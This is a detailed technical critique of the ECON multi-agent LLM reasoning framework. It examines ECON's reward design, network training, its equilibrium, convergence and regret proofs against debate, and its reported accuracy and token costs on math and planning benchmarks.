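The process can run for several rounds. The execution models receive the coordinator's merged answer as feedback, which can indirectly give them some information about the other answers. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that ECON reduces communication between agents but does not eliminate it. By default, the released code uses one round per question in training and up to three in testing. It stops early if the merged answer repeats or if the settings barely change or start to oscillate. Each extra round adds four calls,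 three to generate new answers and one to merge them.

### Rewards for agreement and correctness

After the merge, each execution model receives a reward with three parts:

$$r_i = w_1 A_i + w_2 K_i + w_3 G_i$$

- The action likelihood reward, $A_i$, measures how similar the model's output is to the coordinator's merged answer. It uses cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the directions in which the two lists point.
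- The task-specific reward, $K_i$, is the coordinator's assessment of whether the output is correct or, in planning tasks, relevant.
- The collaborative contribution reward, $G_i$, is the coordinator's assessment of the output's coherence, creativity and contribution to the group's solution.

Each part has a maximum of 1. The listed weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, except when the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, is tested on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. In that case the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which puts more weight on the task.

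Under this formula, agreeing on a wrong answer can pay. Suppose the coordinator in the pizza example adopts $38.40 and marks it correct. An execution model that gave the same answer has a similarity of 1, while one that answered $43.20 has a similarity of 0.9 because most of its text is the same. If both score 0.5 for contribution, their rewards are:

| Who judges correctness | Answers $38.40 (wrong) | Answers $43.20 (right) |
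|---|---|---|
| The coordinator, mistakenly | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| An answer key | 0.50 | 0.86 |

A mistake by the coordinator counts twice, once in the similarity reward and once in the task reward. This could happen often when the coordinator is a copy of the execution models, because it is likely to share their misconceptions.

The second row matters because the released code bases the task reward on whether the number in a model's answer matches the answer key, rather than on the coordinator's judgement. An earlier version of the code's documentation also describes comparing answers with the true answer. With an answer key, the right answer earns more in this example even though the coordinator rejected it. The paper's description and the code therefore define games with different incentives, which matters when interpreting the proofs and experiments.

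In either version, an execution model's belief network learns from the rewards that different settings earn, averaged over many questions, but the model does not pick an answer in order to collect a reward. For example, the similarity reward could favour low temperatures if they make the models' answers more alike and therefore closer to the merged answer. Low temperatures might also improve accuracy on arithmetic, but they would earn the similarity reward even if they made every model repeat the same mistake.

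The weights can also change during training. Xie and colleagues adjust them to reduce the squared difference between each agent's actual and expected reward. This makes rewards more predictable, but it doesn't necessarily make them favour correct answers. The weights also define the payoffs, so adjusting them changes the game while the agents are still learning to play it.

*Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Du, Zhao et al., 2026) reuses ECON's game to identify unmeasured variables in datasets, such as hidden causes of a disease. It replaces the task reward with two others. One depends on evidence from web sources, which gives the agents a check from outside the group. The other multiplies an agent's confidence by the similarity between its answer and the coordinator's, so a confident agent gains even more from agreeing with the coordinator.

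### Training the networks

Besides choosing the settings, each belief network outputs a Q-value, which predicts the total discounted reward that its execution model will earn. Training compares this prediction with a target based on the reward the model actually received. The squared difference is the temporal-difference loss:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q_i^{\text{next}}, \qquad \text{loss}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - Q_i)^2\big]$$

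Here $y_i$ is the target, $r_i$ is the reward at the current step, $Q_i$ is the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over recorded steps. $Q_i^{\text{next}}$ is the best total reward the agent can expect from the next step on, as predicted by a slowly updated copy of the network. The slow updates keep the target from shifting every time the network is trained.

If a network predicts a reward of 0.6 and its model receives 0.8 with no steps remaining, the error is 0.2 and the loss is 0.04. By default, the released code treats each problem as a separate episode with a single decision, and any extra rounds happen inside that decision. This normally leaves no later reward to predict, so the discount factor has no effect.

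A network with a low loss predicts rewards well but does not necessarily earn high ones. Q-learning, the standard method behind this loss, addresses this by choosing the action with the highest predicted reward. In ECON, the belief network outputs its settings directly, and ECON trains the weights that produce them on the same prediction loss. The paper's equations have no separate term that pushes the settings towards higher rewards. The released code adds losses for equilibrium and for improving the merged answer, which may do this.

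Two further networks connect the agents during training. A shared encoder combines their belief lists into a single description of the group, using attention, a mechanism that learns how much each item should influence the others. The mixing network takes this description along with the agents' settings and Q-values, and predicts a reward for the whole group, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}^{\text{tot}} + \lambda_b \sum_i \big(1 - \text{sim}(F_i, C)\big)^2 + \lambda_m \sum_i \left(Q_i - Q_{\text{tot}}\right)^2$$

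The first term is the temporal-difference loss for the group's reward. The second pulls $F_i$, the mixing network's internal representation of agent $i$, towards the coordinator's merged answer $C$, so the training encourages agreement with the coordinator a second time. The third keeps each agent's prediction close to the group's. The last two terms each have a weight of 0.1.

To align each agent's interests with the group's, Xie and colleagues design the mixing network so that a rise in one agent's Q-value never lowers the group's. They also say the mixing network refines every agent's belief network, but in the published algorithm each belief network learns only from its own temporal-difference loss, so it is unclear how the group's prediction changes an individual agent's settings.

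These networks are tiny compared with the language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, they have 1.7 million, or about 0.02% as many. Training is also short:

| Language model | Episodes on GSM8K | Episodes on MATH | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 120 | 1.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 150 | 1.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 150 | 200 | 2.5 million |

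If each episode in the published experiments was one problem, as in the released code, the networks for the two smaller models trained on 100 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems. That is little data for learning how to vary the settings by question, although it might be enough to find settings that work well on average.

Training stops when three conditions hold:

- The coordinator's output, represented as a list of numbers, changes by no more than 0.01.
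- The agents' average reward reaches 0.7, or 0.75 for the 405B model on MATH.
- The total loss changes by no more than 0.0001.

The first condition is informative only if the system answers the same question twice, since answers to different questions should differ. None of the three conditions tests directly for an equilibrium. A direct test would change one agent's rule for choosing settings, hold the other agents' rules fixed, and check whether that agent's expected reward rises. A system could meet all three conditions even if one agent could earn a higher expected reward with a different temperature.

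After training, Xie and colleagues freeze the small networks as well. The belief networks still choose settings for each test question, but they no longer learn from the results.

### Scaling up to nine execution models

A single coordinator has to read every answer, and Xie and colleagues found little gain from giving it more than four execution models. For nine execution models, they use three groups of three, each with its own coordinator, under one central model. The central model writes a general strategy, and each coordinator adapts it for its group. The execution models answer, the coordinators merge the answers within their groups, and the central model merges the three results. One round takes 17 calls: four for strategies, nine for answers and four for merges.

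The aim is for each group to reach a local equilibrium and for the central model to combine these into a global one. To encourage this, the algorithm gives each group an additional reward for similarity between its merged answer and the central model's final answer. It uses this reward to update the group coordinator's parameters, presumably those of a small attached network, because the language models are frozen. The additional reward has no separate term for correctness, so if one group finds the right answer but the central model follows the other two groups to a wrong one, the group that was right receives the lowest additional reward.

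## Do ECON's proofs establish that the system converges?

ECON's stopping rule does not test for an equilibrium, so the case that training reaches one rests on mathematics. Xie and colleagues claim to prove that ECON's game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium and that training brings the agents to it. They also claim that the agents' total regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than a constant times

$$\frac{N\sqrt{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

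where $N$ is the number of agents and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, while the regret of multi-agent debate grows in proportion to $T$. If training runs a hundred times as long, the ECON bound grows tenfold and the regret of debate grows a hundredfold.

Standard theorems can repair ECON's existence proof, but they can't fill the gaps in its convergence and regret proofs. The result about debate also contradicts the paper's own definition of regret. These objections come from checking the proofs line by line, not from a published critique.

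### Existence

At an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others. Fixed-point theorems guarantee that such a point exists if strategies and payoffs are well enough behaved. Xie and colleagues use a theorem by Glicksberg and list three conditions:

- Each agent's set of strategies is compact and convex. Roughly, it has no missing edge points, and it contains every blend of its members.
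- Payoffs change continuously with strategies.
- Each agent's expected payoff is quasi-concave in its own action. For a single setting such as temperature, this means that the payoff has no dip between two peaks.

ECON's reward design does not guarantee quasi-concavity, although the paper says it does. The rewards are scores for the similarity, correctness and contribution of generated text, and those scores can depend on temperature in any way. Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.70 at temperature 0.2, where it follows the usual method reliably, 0.60 at 0.7, and 0.65 at 1.1, where it sometimes finds a better method. That payoff has two peaks, so it is not quasi-concave. Averaging makes quasi-concavity even harder to guarantee, because the average of two single-peaked payoffs can have two peaks if the original peaks are in different places.

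The proof also needs best responses to be upper hemicontinuous. Suppose agent B's strategy approaches a limit, and agent A's best responses approach a limit too. Upper hemicontinuity means that A's limit is a best response to B's limit. The property in the appendix is instead lower hemicontinuity, which requires that every best response to B's limit can be approached by best responses to the strategies leading up to it. Lower hemicontinuity fails even in very simple games.

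One of them is the earlier agreement game, which pays two agents only if both answer R or both answer W. If B picks R and W with equal probability, both answers are best responses for A. If B picks W even slightly more than 50% of the time, A's only best response is W. So as B's probability of picking W falls toward 50%, A's best response stays at W and never approaches R. Upper hemicontinuity does hold in this game, as it does whenever payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact, so this mistake is easy to correct.

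Those two conditions also raise a less visible problem. The proof defines a strategy as a function from an agent's history to its settings, and it treats strategies as close if they agree on any finite list of histories. A history can include past settings, which are real numbers, so there can be infinitely many histories, each with probability zero. Suppose an agent earns 1 for choosing one setting and 0 for choosing another. If it makes the better choice for only finitely many histories, its average payoff is 0. As that finite set expands to take in every history, the strategy approaches one that earns 1, but the average payoff stays at 0. Payoffs are therefore not continuous in the sense that the proof uses.

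Restricting the settings to a finite list solves all of these problems. If both settings move in steps of 0.01, there are 191 temperatures and 81 values of the other setting, or 15,471 pairs. There are only finitely many texts of limited length, so the number of histories over a fixed number of steps is also finite. Nash's theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium if agents may choose their settings at random. Quasi-concavity is no longer needed, because the expected payoff of a random choice is a weighted average of the payoffs of the individual choices. In the temperature example, choosing 0.2 and 1.1 with equal odds earns 0.675. In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for finite action sets without assuming quasi-concavity.

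The repaired theorem does not guarantee that ECON can represent an equilibrium. ECON's belief networks output one pair of settings for each history, so if a game's only equilibria involve random choices, the networks cannot represent any of them.

Having an equilibrium also does not set ECON apart from debate. A debate with a fixed number of rounds is a finite game if answers have a maximum length and someone assigns payoffs to them, so it has an equilibrium too.

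### Training towards an equilibrium

The convergence proof follows the training of each agent's belief network. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that lower its temporal-difference loss, the squared error of its reward predictions. According to the proof, the parameters reach a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero. There the predictions satisfy the Bellman equation:

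$$Q_i(s, a_i) = r_i + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s', a_i')$$

This equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. According to the proof, an agent with correct values must be playing a best response. If every agent plays a best response, the group is at a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

To get from a stationary point to the Bellman equation, Xie and colleagues explicitly assume a network for which the slope of the loss is zero only when the equation holds. Ordinary networks need not have this property. Suppose a network must give the same prediction for two questions, one with a reward of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Its loss is lowest when it predicts 0.5 for both. The errors of 0.3 in opposite directions cancel, so the slope is zero, but both predictions are wrong.

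Correct predictions would not be enough either, because ECON's networks do not choose settings by picking the highest prediction. A network might correctly predict that temperature 0.3 earns 0.7 and temperature 1.5 earns 0.4. The Bellman equation holds even if the agent always uses 1.5.

The published loss can even push the settings the wrong way, because a poor result counts as a perfect match if the network predicted it correctly. If a model's result is 0.4 and its network predicted 0.7, training can lower the loss either by correcting the prediction or by moving towards settings for which the network already predicts 0.4.

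Another difficulty is that all the agents learn at once. When the other agents' settings change, the merged answer can change, and the same action then earns a different reward. The loss each network minimises therefore keeps changing, but the gradient-descent result in the proof applies to a fixed loss.

The agreement game shows how learning can then fail to converge. Suppose A starts with R and B with W, and in every round each agent switches to the best response to the other's last answer. They swap answers every round and never match, because both change at the same time. ECON's networks change more gradually, which may prevent such cycles, but the proof does not show that they are prevented.

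Xie and colleagues also appeal to the mixing network. They prove that raising one agent's prediction never lowers the group's prediction, but only for a network built from layers with non-negative weights. In the paper's description of the mixing network, the predictions pass through attention layers, which can break this rule. Suppose an attention layer averages two predictions, with weights proportional to $e^{5Q}$. If the predictions are 0 and 1, the output is 0.993. Raising the first prediction to 0.5 increases its weight and lowers the output to 0.962. Even without attention layers, the result would not show that the agents' settings approach an equilibrium, because it only relates predictions to each other.

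The system with nine execution models has even less support. According to the appendix, combining the groups' local equilibria preserves the guarantees, but no theorem covers the combination. A change in one group can alter the merged answer, and therefore the rewards in every other group, so those groups' settings may no longer be in equilibrium.

The convergence argument therefore shows only that if all the networks stop changing, and each one's parameters maximize expected reward given the others, the agents are at an equilibrium. This is close to the definition of an equilibrium, and the proof does not show that training meets either condition.

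### The regret bound

The regret proof compares the equilibrium with the strategies the agents are using at step $t$. It splits the difference into errors in the predicted values and losses from choosing worse actions. It then claims that both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Adding up the steps gives the bound, because

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{T}$$

After 10,000 steps, the sum is at most 200. This part of the proof is correct, so the bound depends on whether the errors shrink that fast.

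#### Errors in the predictions

The lemma about prediction errors requires a learning rate of $\eta_0/\sqrt{t}$. The learning rate, or step size, controls how far each new result moves the estimate. The lemma also requires the Robbins–Monro conditions, a standard pair of requirements on step sizes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t^2 < \infty$$

The first requirement ensures that the steps can cover any distance, and the second limits the total effect of noise. The chosen learning rate, $\eta_t = \eta_0/\sqrt{t}$, violates the second because the sum of its squares, $\eta_t^2 = \eta_0^2/t$, has no upper limit. With $\eta_0 = 1$, the sum is about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million. The lemma assumes both this learning rate and a finite sum of squares, so it doesn't apply to any learning rate.

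Learning can still work without the second condition, but the rate in the lemma is too fast. In a simple case, an agent estimates one average reward from noisy results, and at each step $t$ it moves its estimate a fraction $1/\sqrt{t}$ of the way to the latest result. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/4}$. Between step 100 and step 10,000 it falls by a factor of about 3.2, whereas at the lemma's rate it would fall by a factor of 10. The proof gets the faster rate by using a noise term that belongs in the formula for the squared error. At the slower rate, the total error over $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$, which is still sublinear but grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

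The lemma also bounds the wrong error. It compares a network's estimate with an action's value at equilibrium, but the regret formula requires the action's true value under the agents' current strategies. The network's estimates could match the equilibrium values exactly while the agents keep playing badly. The two values are the same only if each question is a single decision with no later rewards.

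One of the paper's general assumptions, concentrability, is supposed to ensure that value estimates approach the truth. It limits the total squared error over $T$ steps to $\kappa^2 T$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. But this bound allows an average squared error of $\kappa^2$ per step forever, so the errors could add up to $\kappa T$.

#### Losses from the agents' choices

For the second part, Xie and colleagues use a result from online convex optimisation, the study of learning by small steps when losses arrive one at a time. The result guarantees that, after $T$ rounds, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most order $\sqrt{T}$. It requires performance to be concave in the strategy, so that moving uphill leads to the best point rather than a local peak, but the lemma does not include this among its listed conditions.

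The omission matters because games can have several equilibria. Suppose each agent receives 1 if both choose R, 0.5 if both choose W, and 0 if their choices differ. If both start by choosing R 20% of the time, the average payoff is 0.2 for choosing R and 0.4 for choosing W. Both agents move towards W and stay there. Each then receives 0.5 less per question than at the R equilibrium, indefinitely, so regret grows linearly. In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues give multiple equilibria as their main reason for changing ECON's target.

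The next claim in the proof is that the loss at the latest step is no greater than the average loss so far. That would be true if the agents never got worse, but they can get worse while learning. An agent that loses nothing for 99 steps and 0.5 on the 100th has an average loss of only 0.005. This error undermines the conclusion that the agents' choices approach the best ones. The error alone does not affect the regret bound, because regret is a sum and the optimisation result already bounds that sum.

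#### Constants and actual training

The bound is also weaker than it looks. It has one explicit factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the appendix's formula for the constant in front contains another. With ECON's discount factor of 0.99, each factor is 100.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent's regret cannot exceed $T/(1-\gamma)$, whatever it does. Suppose $\eta_0$ and the unspecified constants in the prediction-error formula equal 1, and ignore the losses from the agents' choices. ECON's bound is then tighter than this limit only when $T$ exceeds 160,000, but the published runs used 100 to 200 episodes. This problem does not arise if each episode is a single decision, as in the released code.

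The training procedure also differed from the one in the proofs. The appendix lists the optimisers Adam and AdamW, which scale each step using past gradients. It gives learning rates of 0.001 or 0.0005 for the belief networks and mentions no schedule for reducing them. The networks update at an interval of 8. If that means every eight episodes, a run has between 12 and 25 updates, which is very few for a theorem about long-run behaviour.

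Finally, the total regret includes the frozen coordinator among the $N$ agents. If its fixed behaviour performs worse than the equilibrium benchmark, its share of the regret grows linearly however well the other agents learn.

### Debate as a contest

To show that debate does worse, the appendix models it as a constant-sum game, in which the agents' rewards add up to the same total, $c$, so one agent can gain only if another loses. The lemma also assumes that the game has no equilibrium without random choices and that the agents use no-regret learning algorithms. It concludes that each agent falls short by at least a fixed amount in every round. Adding this up over rounds and agents gives regret that grows at least in proportion to $NT/(1-\gamma)$.

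But in a constant-sum game, the agents' regrets cancel. Xie and colleagues define an agent's regret as its value at equilibrium, $V_i^*$, minus its value under current play, $V_i^{\pi_t}$, summed over time. Each step distributes $c$ in total, so the discounted values add up to $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever strategies the agents use. If the equilibrium strategies are best responses in every state, then

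$$\sum_i V_i^*(s) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = \sum_i V_i^{\pi_t}(s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i R_i(T) = 0$$

The total regret is zero for any $T$ and any way of playing. Suppose three agents share a total of 1 and each would earn a third at equilibrium. If one drops to 0.2, the other two together gain the 0.133 it lost. One agent's regret can grow linearly, but the others' combined regret must then be negative and cancel it.

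#### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies shows where the lemma goes wrong. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player A earns 1 if the choices match, and player B earns 1 if they differ.

| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A chooses tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Whatever the two choices are, one player would do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium without random choices. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, and each earns 0.5 on average.

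Now suppose both players are at this equilibrium. In every round, A would have earned 1 by matching B's coin, but it earns only 0.5 on average. This average shortfall of 0.5 per round never shrinks, even though no strategy would earn A more on average, because B's choice is unpredictable. The lemma measures this kind of shortfall by comparing an agent's choice with the best reply to the move its opponent actually made.

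Two other measures give very different results. One is the regret that no-regret algorithms keep sublinear, which compares A's total with what A would have earned by making the choice that was best in hindsight in every round. The other, the ECON paper's definition, compares A's expected payoff with its equilibrium payoff. The table shows A's expected shortfall when both players are at equilibrium.

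| Rounds | Best reply to each actual move | Best single choice in hindsight | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 4 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 40 | 0 |

Only the first measure grows linearly. The proof shows, at most, this linear growth, which the paper then treats as regret under its own definition.

The lemma's explanation, that agents lose out because they must keep choosing at random to avoid exploitation, has the same flaw. At an equilibrium, every action that an agent mixes between earns the same expected payoff, so mixing doesn't lower its payoff. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, A earns 0.5 on average with heads, tails or any mixture of them. Learning theory gives stronger convergence guarantees for two-player constant-sum games than for most others. When both players use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even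 if their latest choices keep cycling.

In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues themselves call the gap "ex-post" and add assumptions to turn it into regret. They assume, among other things, that the other agents stop changing their strategies and that one fixed strategy is best against every move those agents might still make. Matching pennies violates the second assumption, because no fixed strategy matches both heads and tails.

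#### Does ordinary debate fit this model?

In most debates between language models, one agent's good argument can raise every agent's payoff, so the total payoff is not constant. For example, if each agent in the procedure of Du and colleagues earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, three agents would earn 3 in total when all were right and 0 when all were wrong.

The "tit for tat" design of Liang and colleagues, in which agents argue and a judge decides, comes closer, since it would be constant-sum if an agent's only payoff were winning the judge's verdict. But the lemma's assumptions about learning would still fail, because the agents are language models following prompts and do not run a no-regret algorithm over thousands of debates.

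A debate without learning can have linear regret simply because frozen agents that fall short of a benchmark never improve. This also applies to ECON once training ends. The regret bounds therefore differ, $\sqrt{T}$ versus $T$, mostly because ECON is assumed to learn successfully and debate is assumed not to. A fairer comparison would use the same algorithm to tune the debating agents' settings and score both systems with the same payoffs.

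The main text of the ECON paper states the regret bound for debate differently, as $O(\delta_{\max}T/(1-\gamma))$. This is only an upper bound, so it means that regret grows at most linearly with $T$. The same is true of every system with bounded rewards, so the bound cannot show that debate does worse than ECON.

### A conditional result about settings

A narrower guarantee holds. If the payoffs stay fixed and agents can choose at random from a finite list of settings, the game has an equilibrium. If training also brings the whole group's choices towards one particular equilibrium, with the distance shrinking at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, then total regret against that equilibrium grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

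To see why, suppose each question is a single decision and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If there is a 1% chance that the group's settings differ from their equilibrium values, an agent's expected reward can differ by at most 0.01. If that chance is at most $0.5/\sqrt{t}$ at question $t$, the agent loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 questions, or an average of 0.01 per question. Xie and colleagues state the regret result in this conditional form in *DICE*. ECON lacks a proof that training meets the condition.

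Even with that proof, the guarantee would concern temperatures and similar settings, and it would measure success by ECON's rewards. Those rewards can favour settings that make answers less accurate. Suppose that at a low temperature the execution models give nearly identical answers and are right 60% of the time. Their similarity to the merged answer is 1. A model that switches alone to a higher temperature is right 70% of the time, but its similarity falls to 0.8. With ECON's usual weights and an answer key to judge correctness, the rewards are:

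| | Similarity (weight 0.4) | Correctness (weight 0.4) | Total, before the contribution reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the low temperature | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Switches to the higher temperature | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

If the contribution reward is the same in both cases and these are the only two options, no model gains by switching alone, so the low temperature is an equilibrium. Models that stay there have zero regret relative to that equilibrium, even though each could answer ten percentage points more accurately.

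## How accurate and how cheap was ECON in its own tests?

Xie and colleagues tested ECON on six benchmarks. Four contain mathematics problems: GSM8K, the more difficult GSM-Hard, MATH and SVAMP. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In TravelPlanner, the task is to plan a trip that satisfies a user's constraints, such as a budget.

They ran the first five benchmarks on open models such as Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, and TravelPlanner on GPT-4 Turbo. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones leave less room for improvement on such problems. ECON scored 81.5% on MATH with four copies of Llama 3.1 70B. In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 96.8% on 500 MATH problems when it answered alone after reading a few worked examples.

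### The headline gain of 11.2%

In the abstract, Xie and colleagues report that ECON beats existing multi-agent methods by 11.2% on average across the six benchmarks. The body of the paper gives its average gain over individual methods on the five reasoning benchmarks:

| Compared with | ECON's average gain |
|---|---|
| One model told to reason step by step | 25.6% |
| The same, with worked examples in the prompt | 6.3% |
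| Self-consistency with 64 samples | 10.9% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 11.2% |
| rStar | 6.4% |

The 11.2% matches the gain over Tree of Thoughts, which is not a multi-agent method. In Tree of Thoughts, a single model proposes several partial solutions, evaluates them and continues from the best. Xie and colleagues class only rStar in this list as multi-agent. In rStar, a second model checks the first one's reasoning, and the gain over it is 6.4%. They give no five-benchmark average for debate, and they don't say whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points.

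The self-consistency result is also odd, because a vote over 64 samples scored further below ECON than a single answer with worked examples did, and voting normally improves on a single answer. The vote may have used prompts without worked examples. ECON used none either, but a vote with worked examples would have been a stronger baseline.

### Tokens at test time

For Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, ECON used the fewest tokens and was the most accurate of the methods whose tokens Xie and colleagues counted. RAP, another method in the table, uses a single model to search through possible lines of reasoning.

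| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECON | 1,630 | 81.5% |
| Debate, three rounds | 2,155 | 71.6% |
| RAP | 2,653 | 68.7% |
| Self-consistency, 64 samples | 11,917 | 67.4% |

The ECON paper makes the same comparison for two other models and two other benchmarks. The next table shows how many fewer tokens ECON used than three-round debate and how many percentage points more accurate it was.

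| | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 24% fewer, +9.9 | 23% fewer, +3.7 | 20% fewer, +4.9 |
| GSM8K | 19% fewer, +6.4 | 12% fewer, +6.8 | 17% fewer, +6.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 50% fewer, +9.5 | 14% fewer, +5.7 | 23% fewer, +2.4 |

ECON was more accurate than the baseline and used fewer tokens in all nine cases. Its mean gain in accuracy was 6.2 points. Xie and colleagues report an average token saving of 21.4%, but the savings calculated from their token counts average 22.5%. Llama on GSM-Hard raises that average, and the other eight cases average 19%.

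Debate may be a weak baseline, though. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even with more computation. The ECON paper also gives the number of debate rounds but not the number of debating agents, which affects the amount of computation just as much.

ECON used about one-seventh as many tokens as self-consistency, but only because the vote used 64 samples. Each sample took about 186 tokens, so ECON's 1,630 tokens would cover roughly nine. In the other eight cases, ECON's tokens would cover between 6 and 12 samples. Xie and colleagues don't report a vote of that size. Voting usually levels off well before 64 samples, so nine might have scored nearly as well as 64. ECON would then keep most of its 14-point lead on MATH but lose its advantage in token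 use.

### The cost of training

In a summary for general readers, Xie and colleagues describe the saving as "21.4% fewer computational resources". The figure covers only tokens used to answer test questions. ECON also uses tokens for training, which debate and self-consistency don't need.

Training ECON with Llama 3.1 70B on MATH took 150 episodes. If each episode was one problem and used as many tokens as a test question, training took about 245,000 tokens. ECON uses 525 fewer tokens per question than debate, so by this rough estimate it would save as many tokens as training used after about 470 questions. It would therefore reduce total token use for a service that answers thousands of similar questions, but not for a user with only a few.

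Xie and colleagues trained ECON separately on each dataset's training problems, so anyone with a new kind of task would need suitable training problems, and the released code also requires their answers. They could also use those problems to choose a better temperature or prompt for self-consistency, but the paper doesn't include a baseline tuned this way.

### Travel plans

ECON made its largest relative gains on TravelPlanner. In the harder version, the system must look up information such as flights and hotels before it plans. With GPT-4 Turbo, ECON produced acceptable plans for 93 of 1,000 test requests, compared with 37 for three-round debate and 6 for the model alone. When the system received the information in advance, ECON produced 152 acceptable plans, debate 71 and the model alone 44.

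ECON at least doubled debate's success rate in both versions, but still failed on about 85% or more of requests. Xie and colleagues report no token counts for this benchmark, so it's unclear how much computation the extra plans took.

### More models, different models and more communication

Accuracy sometimes fell when a single coordinator had more than four execution models. Xie and colleagues report an 18.1% improvement for the grouped system of nine over the standard system of three.

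The ECON paper describes the increase in resources as moderate but gives no token count for the larger system. One round takes 17 model calls instead of 5, so it probably takes around three times as much compute. The paper also doesn't compare the larger system with a plain vote among nine or more answers, which would show how much of the gain comes from having more attempts.

In another experiment, Llama 3.1 70B remained the coordinator while the execution models varied. The first row below comes from a separate test in which the coordinator was also an 8B model.

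| Coordinator | Execution models | GSM-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three different small models | 45.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B | 51.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three different large models | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three copies of Llama 3.1 405B | 61.3% | 89.2% |

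Xie and colleagues conclude that groups of different models do worse than groups of identical ones because they have more trouble reaching an equilibrium. On MATH, however, the three different small models beat the identical ones by 6.5 points. The different large models did worse than the identical ones on both benchmarks, but that group replaced two copies of Llama 3.1 405B with smaller, older models, which alone could explain the drop.

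The first two rows suggest that much of the accuracy gain comes from the coordinator. On GSM-Hard, using a larger coordinator alone raised accuracy from 29.9% to 48.7%, which is 87% of the way to the score with four 70B models. On MATH, it closed only about a third of the gap. A strong coordinator can write a better plan, choose better among the answers, or solve the problem itself while merging them, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

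Finally, Xie and colleagues let the execution models communicate fully. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.1% in relative terms, or about 0.6 percentage points, and raised token use by 42.4%. Communication improved accuracy in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark and reduced it in two.

This supports the paper's claim that ECON loses little by keeping the models apart. But the difference is too small to interpret with confidence, because the paper gives no error bars and some of its scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than that. Llama 3.1 70B with ECON scores 92.7% on GSM8K in the token comparison and 96.7% in the communication test. The 8B model, also on GSM8K, scores 80.3% in the communication test but about 87.6% in a test that removes parts of the system.

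### Equilibrium, trained settings or a hint?

The coordinator's short plan, the trained settings and the merging of answers could each raise ECON's accuracy without an equilibrium.

The plan seems to matter most. When Xie and colleagues removed it, accuracy on MATH with Llama 3.1 70B fell from 81.5% to 71.4%, about the same as the 71.6% for debate, whose agents received no such plan. ECON's lead over self-consistency fell from 14 points to 4, and the trained settings, the merge and any effect of equilibrium together account for what remains. Giving the same plan to a single model and taking a vote would be an easy way to test how much the rest of ECON adds.

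A longer plan that included an answer also did badly, at 72.3%, possibly because a mistake in a detailed plan misleads all three execution models, whereas a brief plan lets them work independently.

The training rewards also affected accuracy. It was 77.6% without the reward for correctness, 76.2% without the reward for contributing to the group's solution, and 74.3% with only the reward for resembling the merged answer. When Xie and colleagues replaced the rewards with random numbers, accuracy fell to 62.71%. The paper lists exactly the same score for a single model with worked examples. Two such different systems are unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so one of the figures may be a copying error, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that training helps.

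Removing the shared encoder, which combines information about the agents during training, lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 8.8 points across six tests. This is better evidence that the training design affects the result. It doesn't show that the agents reach an equilibrium, because a different design can lead to better or worse settings whether or not they do.

Xie and colleagues write that accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks improved by an average of 14% once the system reached equilibrium, and they refer to the table that reports the plan and reward tests. That table covers only MATH and doesn't compare the system before and after equilibrium. It contains one difference of 14%, between ECON with the short plan and ECON without it (81.47 / 71.35 = 1.14).

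None of these tests compares learned settings with fixed ones while keeping the rest of the system the same. In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues made this comparison for the newer system, using Qwen3-4B on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. A single model averaged 76.4%, three agents with fixed settings averaged 78.5%, and three agents with learned settings averaged 79.8%. Learning the settings added 1.3 points, less than the 2.1 points gained by moving from one agent to three.

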